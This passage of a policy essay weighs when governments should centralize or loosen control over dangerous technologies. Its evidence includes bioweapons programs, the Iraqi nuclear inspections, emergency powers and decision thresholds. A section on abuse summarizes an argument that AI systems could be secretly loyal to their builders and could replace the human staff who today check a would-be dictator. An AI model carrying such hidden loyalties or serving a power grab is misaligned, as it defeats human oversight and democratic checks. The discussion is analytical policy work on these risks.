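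Buffers can also disappear. Toner mentions that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, and then only defenses already in place would help. Air filters that are already running need no further deployment to work against the next airborne pathogen, whereas a new virus requires deploying another vaccine. This is a good reason to pay for broad-spectrum defenses before anyone knows which threat will come first.

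### Must defenders cover everything?

The obvious objection is the defender's dilemma, in which an attacker needs only one gap. If ten independent defenses each have a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 60 per cent. An attacker who can identify the weakest defense will do better than one who picks a target at random.

Simultaneous pandemics would make this worse. If factories need six months to make enough of one new vaccine for everybody, they need 18 months to make enough of three. Laboratories and hospitals would also have to divide their capacity. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

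Mirror bacteria would be even harder to defend against. Immune systems might not recognize them and many drugs might not bind to them, so an entire stock of vaccines and antibiotics could be useless.

Broad defenses partly answer this objection because they block the few routes of infection instead of targeting each pathogen. Three airborne viruses don't use up a filter three times as fast as one, although the air still has to be clean enough to stop the most contagious of them. Filters and ultraviolet light should also work on mirror bacteria, since neither depends on whether molecules are left- or right-handed. But bacteria can grow in soil, plants and animals, where air cleaning can't reach them. The objection therefore seems right for mirror bacteria, and preventing anyone from making them is probably better than relying on defense. Prevention would require control over one narrow line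 of research, which is far less than general surveillance.

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that central restrictions have a worse version of the same weakness. Keeping dangerous AI from spreading relies on a single chokepoint, which could fail if one discovery made models much cheaper to train. If nobody had invested in other defenses by then, the damage would be greater. Resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, spreads defenses across society, so one failure matters less. A pathogen attack also takes several steps, and defenders can intervene at each one.

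Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. When worms spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage, developers improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and got better at patching. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than people do were freely available for years, and they ended up helping defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

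This history is much less reassuring about biology, where the first serious failure may kill too many people for trial and error to work. Kapoor and Narayanan's biological examples also rely partly on screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which are modest forms of central control. Their argument is stronger against licensing every AI model than against controlling a few physical inputs.

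Speed is also disputed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that assumptions about what AI can't do will then stop holding. If that happened, the buffer before frontier capabilities become public might shrink from months to weeks, and society could adapt only with defenses it already had. Kapoor and Narayanan think public access already lags the frontier by a few months at most, and treat this as a reason to build resilience quickly. A shorter buffer makes both restriction and late defense less useful, which is a reason to start building defenses early under either arrangement.

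### When defensive work helps attackers

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI work meant for defense can also speed up offense. A tool that finds flaws for developers to fix will find the same flaws for an attacker. Attackers may also adopt such tools faster, because they can use whatever works, while operators of critical systems need assurance that a tool is reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no standard method for providing this assurance. They also cite a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

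Some defenses help attackers more than others. Air filters give attackers almost nothing to copy, but a scanner that finds thousands of flaws helps them a great deal unless defenders receive it early and can patch what it finds. Planners should therefore judge a defensive AI tool by how many exposed flaws remain after its release, because a tool could find more flaws and still leave everyone less safe.

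### What progress and stalls would count for

| Defense | Progress that would support loosening control | Stall that would count toward tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air and respirators | Coverage passes the level needed for a highly contagious virus, and drills confirm it | Coverage stays low for years although the equipment is cheap and money is available |
| Vaccines and antivirals | Repeated drills deliver protection against an unannounced pathogen before the simulated outbreak gets out of hand | Trials succeed, but production or delivery still takes longer than the outbreak allows |
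| Finding and fixing flaws | Most systems, including those of hospitals and schools, install fixes before attackers can use the flaws | Unpatched flaws accumulate after developers have received more staff and money |
| Memory-safe and verified software | Critical systems use it, and independent attackers who may try any route rarely succeed | New code keeps adding flaws faster than developers replace old code |

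Progress in a defense justifies loosening only the controls that guard against the same threat. For example, more secure software doesn't justify ending the screening of DNA orders, nor does cleaner air justify allowing work on mirror bacteria. Exposed time should also be at or near zero, because loosening a control usually shortens the buffer. Before ending a six-month delay on releasing certain AI models, a government should check that defenders can manage without those six months.

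Stalled progress is harder to interpret, since it may not reflect whether the defense can work. Resilience benefits everyone a little, so each company or agency has a reason to let others fund it. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI alone reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government is bad at, whereas restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the executive branch.

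When progress on a defense stalls, a government should first find out whether more money, more staff or simpler rules would restart it. If so, central control is a poor substitute, except perhaps to briefly delay the release of a dangerous capability while defenders catch up. The case for lasting central control is much stronger if well-funded defenders keep failing against attackers who adapt, or if the defense works but can't reach most people before the capability does.

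## Evidence for loosening central control

A government that tightens control because its defenses have failed also needs to know what would justify loosening it. The control may have stopped working, so that people give up freedom for little protection. Or it may have become unnecessary, because ordinary defenses now stop the attacks it was meant to prevent. The first case is easier to recognize, since each assumption behind central control can visibly fail.

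### Hidden programs that came to light late

An authority can't enforce a ban if it can't detect violations, and the clearest sign that it can't is a large forbidden program that ran for years before outsiders understood it. The Soviet Union had one despite the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a University of Maryland research center, the British draft of the treaty banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, months before the treaty was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its program.

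The Soviets kept their biological weapons program more secret than their nuclear one because biological weapons were about to become illegal, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Its civilian branch, Biopreparat, was the hub of a network of more than forty sites, according to *Biohazard*, the memoir of Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992. The first Biopreparat defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in 1989, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. He revealed a program ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CISSM says that nobody outside knows whether or when the program closed for good.

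Before the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear center twice a year, but saw only the areas Iraq had declared, not much more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). After the war, UN inspectors with much wider access found a secret program that had employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the program's value at $5 billion to $10 billion and say that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

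Even the wider access left gaps. Iraq released much more about its centrifuges and bomb design only after General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995, according to FAS. The disclosures that month included a plan, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait, that could have been turned into a crash program, according to an IAEA report. South Africa's program came to light when the country declared it in 1993, after building seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantling them by 1991 (SIPRI 2023).

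In these cases, defectors, a lost war and a voluntary declaration revealed far more than routine inspection did. But the cases are weak evidence against a strong central authority, because the biological treaty had no inspectors and routine inspectors in Iraq could visit only declared areas. The UN inspections in Iraq are a better test. Inspectors worked there for four years before Kamel defected and still missed important parts of the program.

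Two useful measurements are how old a violation was when somebody found it, and who found it. Both leave out violations nobody has found, but a method biologists use to count fish can roughly estimate their number. Suppose inspectors find 12 hidden laboratories, and informants separately report ten, four of which the inspectors also found. The inspectors found 40 per cent of the informants' laboratories. If their 12 are also about 40 per cent of the total, there are about 30. The two lists contain 18 different laboratories, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, since both groups tend to miss the best-hidden ones.

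### Whether inspectors can keep up

Technology may also make secret programs easier to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between concealment and detection. Concealment starts at 20 on an index and detection at 50. AI and other tools raise concealment quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis. If *x* is concealment minus detection, the chance of discovering a program is

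0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4*x*))

That is almost 100 per cent at the start, 55 per cent when the two are level, and never below 10 per cent. The model assumes one secret attempt to build a bomb every 20 years. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years. "Large upgrades" means three early improvements in detection instead of two modest ones, which also make it more precise. In the last two columns, states attempt more programs when they are unlikely to be caught.

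| Time for concealment to double at first | Modest upgrades | Large upgrades | Modest upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

According to the model's formulas, concealment overtakes modestly upgraded detection after about six years in the slowest scenario, four years in the middle one and 13 months in the fastest. In the fastest scenario, the large upgrades delay that moment by only about four months. They hardly reduce the risk if the rate of attempts stays constant. If attempts rise, the upgrades cut the expected number of undetected programs by more than a third, but the chance of at least one undetected program is still 59 per cent.

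Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. They chose the index values for plausibility and support the attempt rate partly with secret programs discovered since 1991, evidence that leaves out any programs that stayed hidden. On the other hand, each program in the model faces only one chance of detection, while real inspectors can return. Their claim that raising the 10 per cent minimum to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios also seems wrong, since their formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent.

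If concealment improves that fast, they recommend export controls, limits on releasing AI models, and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons. Some of these are new central controls, so poor detection is not automatically a reason to loosen control. After Iraq, for example, the IAEA got broader inspection rights in countries that agreed to them. The case for loosening is stronger if such fixes keep failing or would require watching everyone. Even when the threat is real, a control that stops no attackers has only drawbacks, though one that stops half of them may still be worth keeping.

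### Powers that outlive their purpose

A central authority with good information can also misuse it. The closest large body of evidence concerns states of emergency, which let a government bypass some democratic limits. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk of erosion were 2 per cent a year, it would be 3.5 per cent during an emergency.

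The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the same work, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), covered the same period and number of countries but put the increase at 59 per cent. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an article by the same two researchers in Good Authority, says this figure takes economic development and inequality into account. When a significant decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. In Turkey, the government used emergency powers after the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000.

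This doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline, because leaders who already want more power may be more likely to declare them. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness and also make it worse. If an emergency is only a symptom, it can still be a good signpost, but ending it would not fix the underlying problem.

The cause of an emergency may also affect the risk of democratic decline. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* links democratic decline to emergencies over man-made events, and finds less abuse where courts are independent and the opposition can oversee the government. The effect of natural disasters is disputed. IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* reports that repeated disasters make democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, mainly through emergency measures that are hard to reverse. Central control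 over dangerous technology would respond to a man-made threat, so the link Peltz finds between man-made emergencies and democratic decline is probably the more relevant evidence.

A government can keep its powers while respecting their expiry dates, so tracking those dates is not enough. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government issued numerous presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The law review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* says there is little robust evidence that terrorism leads to democratic decline. It tentatively suggests that any such effect comes mostly through corrosive politics and the growth of the state's repressive apparatus. Counting staff, databases and searches may therefore be more informative than counting formal extensions.

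Auditors would need very large samples to rule out misuse. If they check 300 randomly chosen searches and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident only that less than about 1 per cent of all searches are misused. An authority that makes a million searches a year could still be misusing up to about 10,000 of them. If the authority refuses access to some of the sampled records, auditors should count those as failures, since otherwise officials could hide the worst cases.

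AI could weaken the remaining checks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report by the research group Forethought, argues that even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants to obey them. A leader who replaced these people with loyal AI systems would no longer need them. AI systems might also be secretly loyal to whoever built them, and a few officials might keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

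This argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, so it rests on reasoning rather than past coups. But it exposes a weakness in the usual signposts of abuse. Pasechnik's defection and Kamel's departure mattered because people inside a secret program can leave and talk. An authority staffed by loyal AI systems might have no such people, so an absence of leaks would no longer be reassuring. Planners could instead track how many people would have to agree before the authority used force, and whether outside auditors can test its AI systems without relying on the authority's own tools.

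Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single central AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government creates one, they want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee it. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. An attempt to remove safeguards should therefore count as a warning, even if no one has yet misused the project's powers.

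### A fault that spreads everywhere

Central control can fail without any abuse if every office depends on the same part. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government with a single AI supplier would have the same hidden loyalties and security flaws in all its systems, including its weapons. The signpost for loosening control is a single fault that disables protection everywhere. Officials can look for one in drills by switching off a component and measuring how much protection remains.

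Suppose ten regional offices screen DNA orders, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten offices fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. But if the offices share software that has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that makes them all fail, that chance is at least 1 per cent.

Using ten different systems isn't always safer, however. The chance that at least one of them fails during the year is 40 per cent, and an attacker who can choose where to order will look for that one. It would be better to have two independent systems check every order, because an attacker would have to get past both. This can be done under central control, so a shared fault is first a reason to add a second check. It becomes a reason to loosen control if the authority refuses to add one, or if drills keep finding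 new shared faults.

### Why a quiet record settles so little

Suppose none of these failures appears and no attack happens for ten years. Supporters of control will say that it works, and opponents will say that there was never much to prevent. The quiet record can't settle the argument, for the following reasons:

1. If the threat is real and control stops every attack, there are no attacks.
2. If nobody is both able and willing to attack, there are also no attacks.
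3. An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation.
4. Ten quiet years are equally likely under both explanations, so they favor neither.

The record alone therefore can't justify either keeping or ending control. It does count against the possibility that control is useless and people have been lucky. Suppose officials start by giving equal weight to perfect control, no threat, and useless control with an attack every ten years on average. After ten years without an attack, they should put the chances at about 42, 42 and 16 per cent respectively.

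The argument is weakest in step 1, which assumes that controls stop every attack. Suppose instead that the threat is real and an attack gets past the controls every 20 years on average. The probability of ten quiet years is then 61 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there is no threat. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the odds after ten quiet years are about five to three in favor of no threat. A long quiet period can therefore be slight evidence that the danger was exaggerated, though an authority would probably claim the opposite.

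Inspectors in Iraq faced a similar problem. By December 1998 there were no key nuclear disarmament issues outstanding, according to an IAEA text that the Acronym Institute reproduces. But the agency's remaining concerns included a lack of evidence that Iraq had definitively abandoned its program. More inspections that found nothing could not have removed that doubt completely, because a well-hidden program would have produced much the same results as an abandoned one.

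### Looking for better evidence

Foiled attempts can help show whether a threat is real. If people are trying to build weapons, working controls should lead to refused orders, seized equipment and convictions. A lack of such cases is evidence against a threat only if inspectors would have noticed the attempts. Suppose inspectors catch 80 per cent of planted test violations and find no real attempt in ten years. If real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were probably fewer than four real attempts in that time.

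That figure applies only while control is in force. Some people may not have tried because they expected inspectors to stop them, and they might try once the inspectors leave. The authority also has a reason to exaggerate the number. Rooney (2017), in *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, argues that emergency powers give leaders an incentive to invite the crises that let them use those powers. Similarly, an authority whose survival depends on foiling plots may find them, or have undercover officers encourage them. A court or outside panel should therefore confirm that the suspects had some real ability to cause harm, and exclude plots that depended on the officers' help.

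If independent trials show that ordinary defenses stop a realistic attack without the authority's help, people don't need central control to protect them from that attack, whether or not anyone is planning one. But trials cover only the attacks that the testers think of. The testers also need access to technology that the authority restricts, so the authority must not be able to choose the testers or refuse them access.

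Governments can also test looser control in one domain. Catastrophes are too rare to show the effect, but the test could measure violations of safety rules, which are more common. For example, a government could inspect a randomly chosen 200 of 400 licensed laboratories once a year instead of every three months, then send surprise auditors to all 400. If less frequent inspections raised the share of laboratories with serious violations from 10 to 20 per cent, the audits would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

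A small trial can still mislead. Attackers might move to the places with looser rules, which would make loosening look more dangerous than it would be nationwide. They might also wait until the whole country has loosened its rules, which would make loosening look safer than it is. Trials also suit only reversible steps. A government can make inspections frequent again, but nobody can take back a published AI model or the recipe for a virus.

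### Why the return trigger has to come first

A *return trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, for loosening control. It has to be in place before control begins because the default tends to prevail when the evidence is ambiguous. After a quiet decade, powers that continue until somebody proves them unnecessary will probably remain in force, while powers that lapse unless somebody proves them necessary will probably end. The choice of default therefore largely determines how long control lasts, so people should make that choice before anyone's job or budget depends on continued control.

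A later change of government may not solve this problem. In their Good Authority article, Lührmann and Rooney argue that new leaders who inherit emergency powers have less reason to restore the old rules while trying to secure their own position. Paul Nitze's conditions for missile defense are a useful precedent for committing early.

The table suggests what return triggers could cover.

| Sign | What to try first | When it favors loosening |
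|---|---|---|
| Violations go unnoticed for years | Inspect undeclared sites and protect informants | Inspectors still miss planted violations after these repairs |
| Officials misuse powers or refuse auditors | Dismiss them and give the powers to another body | The new body does the same |
| One fault disables protection everywhere | Add an independent second check | Drills keep finding shared faults |
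| Independent teams find that ordinary defenses stop realistic attacks | Repeat the trials with new attackers | The results hold where defenses are weakest |

Misuse is the hardest of these to deal with if the threat persists, because keeping the powers and removing them could both be dangerous. The powers can go to another body only if one already exists and its staff know how to do the work.

### Attackers who wait

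The main objection to a return trigger is that attackers can plan around it. If a law says that control ends on January 1, 2040, a patient group can study quietly until then and attack on January 2. Suppose two new groups a year want to attack, and half of them wait. After ten years, ten groups would be ready to attack as soon as control ends.

Many individuals would probably give up long before a control's exit date, if Righetti's guesses about persistence are right. States are more patient, as the Soviet program showed by expanding for two decades after 1972. Exit dates are therefore most dangerous for controls on states and for controls whose end would let many actors use knowledge they had already collected.

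Ending central control when a condition is met is safer than ending it on a set date, but only if attackers can't bring about the condition themselves. If control ends after five years without a foiled attempt, attackers can help end it by waiting. They gain much less by waiting if control ends only when defenses stop a realistic attack in independent trials, because the attack they were planning is then more likely to fail. Keeping the condition secret would also make waiting harder, but then nobody outside the authority could insist that it keep its promise to give up control.

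Expiry dates are still useful for powers over the public, such as searching private messages, because a legislature then has to defend each renewal openly. Physical controls, such as a limit on who may sell synthetic DNA, can continue under a separate law until the defenses have passed their trials. An attacker who waits for the searches to end would still be unable to order the DNA.

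## Weighing the signposts together and setting the thresholds

Even good trials leave some doubt about whether defenses will hold, so a government has to decide how sure it must be before it switches. That depends on how bad each mistake would be and how much evidence several signposts provide when they all change at once.

### How sure a government must be

Let *p* be the probability that pluralistic security will fail in some domain within the planning period. A government can then make two mistakes. If it centralizes although pluralistic security would have held, the false alarm causes a loss *F*. If it leaves power spread out although pluralistic security is going to fail, the missed alarm causes a loss *M*. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from centralizing and *p* × *M* from staying put, so centralizing is better if

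*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed alarm is four times as bad as a false one, *F* is 1, *M* is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. At that threshold, a government would centralize while still thinking pluralistic security will probably hold.

Doctors have had the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the formula above, with *M* as the benefit and *F* as the harm. Few doctors use it, because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones they follow in practice. Governments may well avoid it for the same reason.

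*M* has to be a net figure too, since central control may not work. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm, and central control would do 1 unit of harm but prevent half of the catastrophe's. *M* is then 5 − 1 = 4. If control would prevent only a fifth of the catastrophe's harm, *M* falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 0.5. If it would prevent a tenth, *M* is zero and centralizing is never worthwhile, however likely pluralistic security is to fail.

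The rule also requires *p* and *M* to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this condition fails when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. Doctors who use the chance of a clot in both numbers count it twice. Security planners could make the same mistake by defining failure as a catastrophe and then discounting *M* because a catastrophe might not happen. The medical solution is to take the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the event itself:

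threshold risk = harm of treatment / share of the risk that treatment removes

In the example, control does a tenth as much harm as a catastrophe and removes half the risk, so the threshold is 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by a weight for how much the patient minds it. Someone who considers lost freedom twice as bad as the original estimate would therefore accept control only if the risk were at least 40 per cent.

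### The gap between switching and returning

Switching has costs of its own, such as training inspectors and compensating companies that have to close. Let *K* be the cost of centralizing and *R* the cost of going back. A pluralistic society should centralize only if the expected gain also covers *K*, and a centralized one should return only if the gain covers *R*:

centralize if *p* > (*F* + *K*)/(*F* + *M*)

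return if *p* < (*F* − *R*)/(*F* + *M*)

With *K* and *R* both at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.1. Between them, a society should keep its current arrangement. So two countries with the same evidence and values could reasonably have different arrangements because they started with different ones.

The gap also prevents constant switching. With a single threshold of 0.2, a government whose estimate moved between 0.18 and 0.22 each year would keep setting up an inspectorate and dissolving it.

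If *R* is as large as *F*, the return threshold is zero, and even proof that pluralistic security would hold doesn't justify returning to it. *R* grows as independent laboratories close and officials get used to their powers, so a return trigger can become useless while it is still formally in force. Centralization prompted by a false alarm also lasts much longer if nobody can reverse it, which raises *F* and is a reason to demand more evidence before centralizing.

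These formulas treat each decision as final, but a government can often wait and learn more. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) studies this problem for a firm deciding whether to enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. The firm should enter only when the price is higher than its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leave only when the price is lower than its running costs minus the interest on the cost of exit. Dixit found a significant gap between the entry and exit prices even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

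Waiting can be valuable in security as well. Suppose *p* is 0.4, so centralizing now has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1.6 for never centralizing. A one-year trial will show for certain whether pluralistic security is going to fail, and the government can switch as soon as it has the result. If failure is coming, there is a 10 per cent chance that it comes before the result. The expected loss from waiting is then

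0.4 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.34

The example shows that passing the threshold is not always a reason to act at once, although no real trial is that conclusive and lead times rule out an instant switch. Waiting is better in the example unless the chance of failure during the year exceeds about 64 per cent. A society that waits may lose millions of people, not only money as Dixit's firm could, so the case for waiting depends on the trial finishing quickly.

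### Why the two camps would set different thresholds

All these numbers are disputed judgments. Nobody can measure the loss from a world government that never gives up power, or add it to pandemic deaths without deciding how the two compare. Even *p* is partly a judgment about politics. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance, and that a given balance affects the world mostly through strategy and geopolitics. A cost ratio that is harmless among allies could be disastrous among rivals.

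*M* may not rise steadily as attack gets easier. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, partly because the wars that do happen are then large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This probably doesn't apply to contagious pathogens, because making an attack with them easier doesn't make it smaller. For rivalry between states, though, a higher *p* could come with a lower *M*.

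The values in the table are invented to represent the two sides' arguments.

| Main concern | *F* | *M* | *K* | *R* | Centralize above | Return below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap weapons of mass harm | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Both dangers | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A permanent, abusive authority | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Suppose the person in the first row thinks *p* is 0.4 and the person in the last row thinks it is 0.1. If they swapped estimates, the first would still centralize and the last would still refuse. Agreeing on the evidence would not end their dispute, because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

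Strong enough evidence can still settle the matter. Above 0.56 everyone in the table would centralize, and below 0.02 everyone would return to pluralism. Anything that lowers *F* or *R*, such as limiting control to one domain or making its powers expire, also brings the two camps closer together. A person who fears the authority may accept licensed DNA synthesis at a level of risk where they would reject general surveillance.

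### When four signposts count as one

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a reading supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the reading if pluralistic security will fail, divided by its probability if pluralistic security will hold. If a reading would appear in 60 per cent of worlds where pluralistic security fails and 20 per cent of worlds where it holds, the ratio is 3. To update *p*, planners convert it to odds and multiply those odds by the ratio. A quiet record has a ratio close to 1, for the reasons given in the previous section, so it hardly changes the odds.

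Suppose *p* starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and four signposts each give a reading that favors failure 3 to 1. If the signposts are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the odds become 81 to 9 and *p* rises to 0.9. If all four reflect a single cause, they count only once, so the odds become 3 to 9 and *p* rises to 0.25. Under the thresholds in the middle row of the table, centralizing is required at 0.9 but not at 0.25.

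Signposts are independent, in the sense used here, if they don't tend to move together when pluralistic security isn't failing. They should move together when it is failing, but other causes may also move them together. For example, a new AI model that writes much better code could make attacks cheaper, enable more people to carry them out, increase the number of incidents and uncover flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, and defenders could still catch up a year later.

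Signposts can also move together for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. A frightening attack leads companies to report more incidents and experts to raise their estimates of the number of capable actors. A war would affect both incidents and defensive budgets. Planners can also link two signposts by using the same figure for both. For example, the lag between open-weight and closed models is both a proxy for the spread of capability and a measure of the time defenders have to prepare, so a wrong estimate of the lag makes both signposts wrong.

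AI test scores suggest that a single cause could explain much of the variation across different measures. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models, and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different fields agreed nearly as well as those from the same field. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in scores among frontier models. Epoch AI notes that part of this agreement arises because newer models beat much older ones at almost everything. Security signposts can also look related because they all rise over time.

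Some tests give different results because they measure different abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a single number for each model's ability and finds that it predicts scores well, but it also cites an analysis with a second factor, for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Safety tests are less alike. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight of them across 134 models and found that they measure about three separate abilities, so together they provide more evidence than one test but much less than eight independent ones. How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was.

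Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this loss of information mathematically. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, often a remarkably small number. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate sources have errors that follow a bell curve, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. They are then worth

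*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent sources. The table applies this to the four signposts, each with a ratio of 3 and a starting *p* of 0.1.

| Correlation between errors | Number of independent signposts that four are worth | Resulting *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The answer falls below 0.3 once the correlation passes about 0.75. Adding more signposts doesn't help much. If the correlation is 0.5, even a hundred signposts are worth fewer than two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for the security signposts, and planners can't use the one for AI benchmarks because it describes scores rather than errors. Planners should therefore calculate *p* for a range of correlations and be suspicious of any decision that requires the correlation to be low.

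In their work on the Dutch monitoring system, Haasnoot and colleagues also recommend correcting for correlated signposts to avoid overconfidence. They still advise tracking several, since one signal is unlikely to justify changing strategy in a complex system. The best additions are signposts that a new AI model would barely affect, such as the share of homes that receive a respirator in a drill.

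### Evidence about today's balance

Planners also have to specify which failure *p* refers to. Pluralistic security could fail in the next five years because attackers are temporarily ahead, or it could fail permanently because the mature balance favors offense. Most signposts measure today's balance and are much weaker evidence about the mature one.

One reason is that, as Garfinkel and Dafoe found, growing investment by both sides often helps attackers first and defenders later. They argue that progress in AI and robotics will in effect scale up a conflict, since it lets each side deploy more weapons and find more software flaws.

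Attack could therefore be getting easier now whether offense or defense wins in the end. Suppose the cost of attack relative to defense has fallen for three years. The chance of seeing this might be 90 per cent if pluralistic security is going to fail within five years, and 30 per cent if it isn't. That ratio of 3 raises *p* for the next five years from 0.1 to 0.25. For the mature balance, the chance might be 90 per cent if offense wins and 70 per cent if defense does. That ratio of about 1.3 raises *p* only from 0.1 to 0.125.

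Such a fall gives a government a reason for temporary control, but very little for permanent control. The government would learn more about the mature balance from the marginal cost ratio and from tests against well-funded defenders.

### A ladder instead of a single threshold

A single threshold also makes too much depend on a rough estimate. If the threshold is 0.3, a government does nothing at 0.29 and replaces its whole security arrangement at 0.31, although nobody can estimate *p* that precisely. A ladder of responses avoids this jump. The government starts preparing when signals are weak, and stronger signals justify a limited switch.

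Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by statistical significance, which is how often chance alone would produce a trend at least as clear as the one observed. As an example, they call a signal strong if that figure is below 5 per cent, moderate if it is between 5 and 15 per cent, and weak if it is between 15 and 25 per cent. These percentages do not measure how likely the current policy is to fail, and a highly significant trend can still be too small to matter. The Delta Programme did not adopt the grades.

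The grades still rest on a useful principle, that how reliable a signal must be depends on the consequences of acting on it. Haasnoot and colleagues would accept a weak signal for preparation or research, but want a more reliable one for large, long-lasting investments. They make an exception when waiting is too dangerous, especially if projections confirm the weak signal.

In its first assessment, the Delta Programme used a simpler test of a signal's strength. It asked whether observations and model simulations both supported the signal, and whether there was a plausible explanation for it. A security agency could similarly call a signal strong only if it appears in both supervised trials and real incidents, and investigators understand the method behind it.

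Each step on a security ladder needs its own values, because *M* is now the extra loss that step would prevent. The values below are again invented.

| Response | *F* | *M* | *K* | *R* | Start above | Undo below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register DNA synthesis machines and draft licensing rules | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| License a few DNA synthesis providers | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
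| General surveillance | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

Preparation takes so few resources here that a *p* of 0.1 is enough to justify it. Licensing is justified if *p* reaches 0.2. General surveillance requires far more evidence and is much harder to undo.

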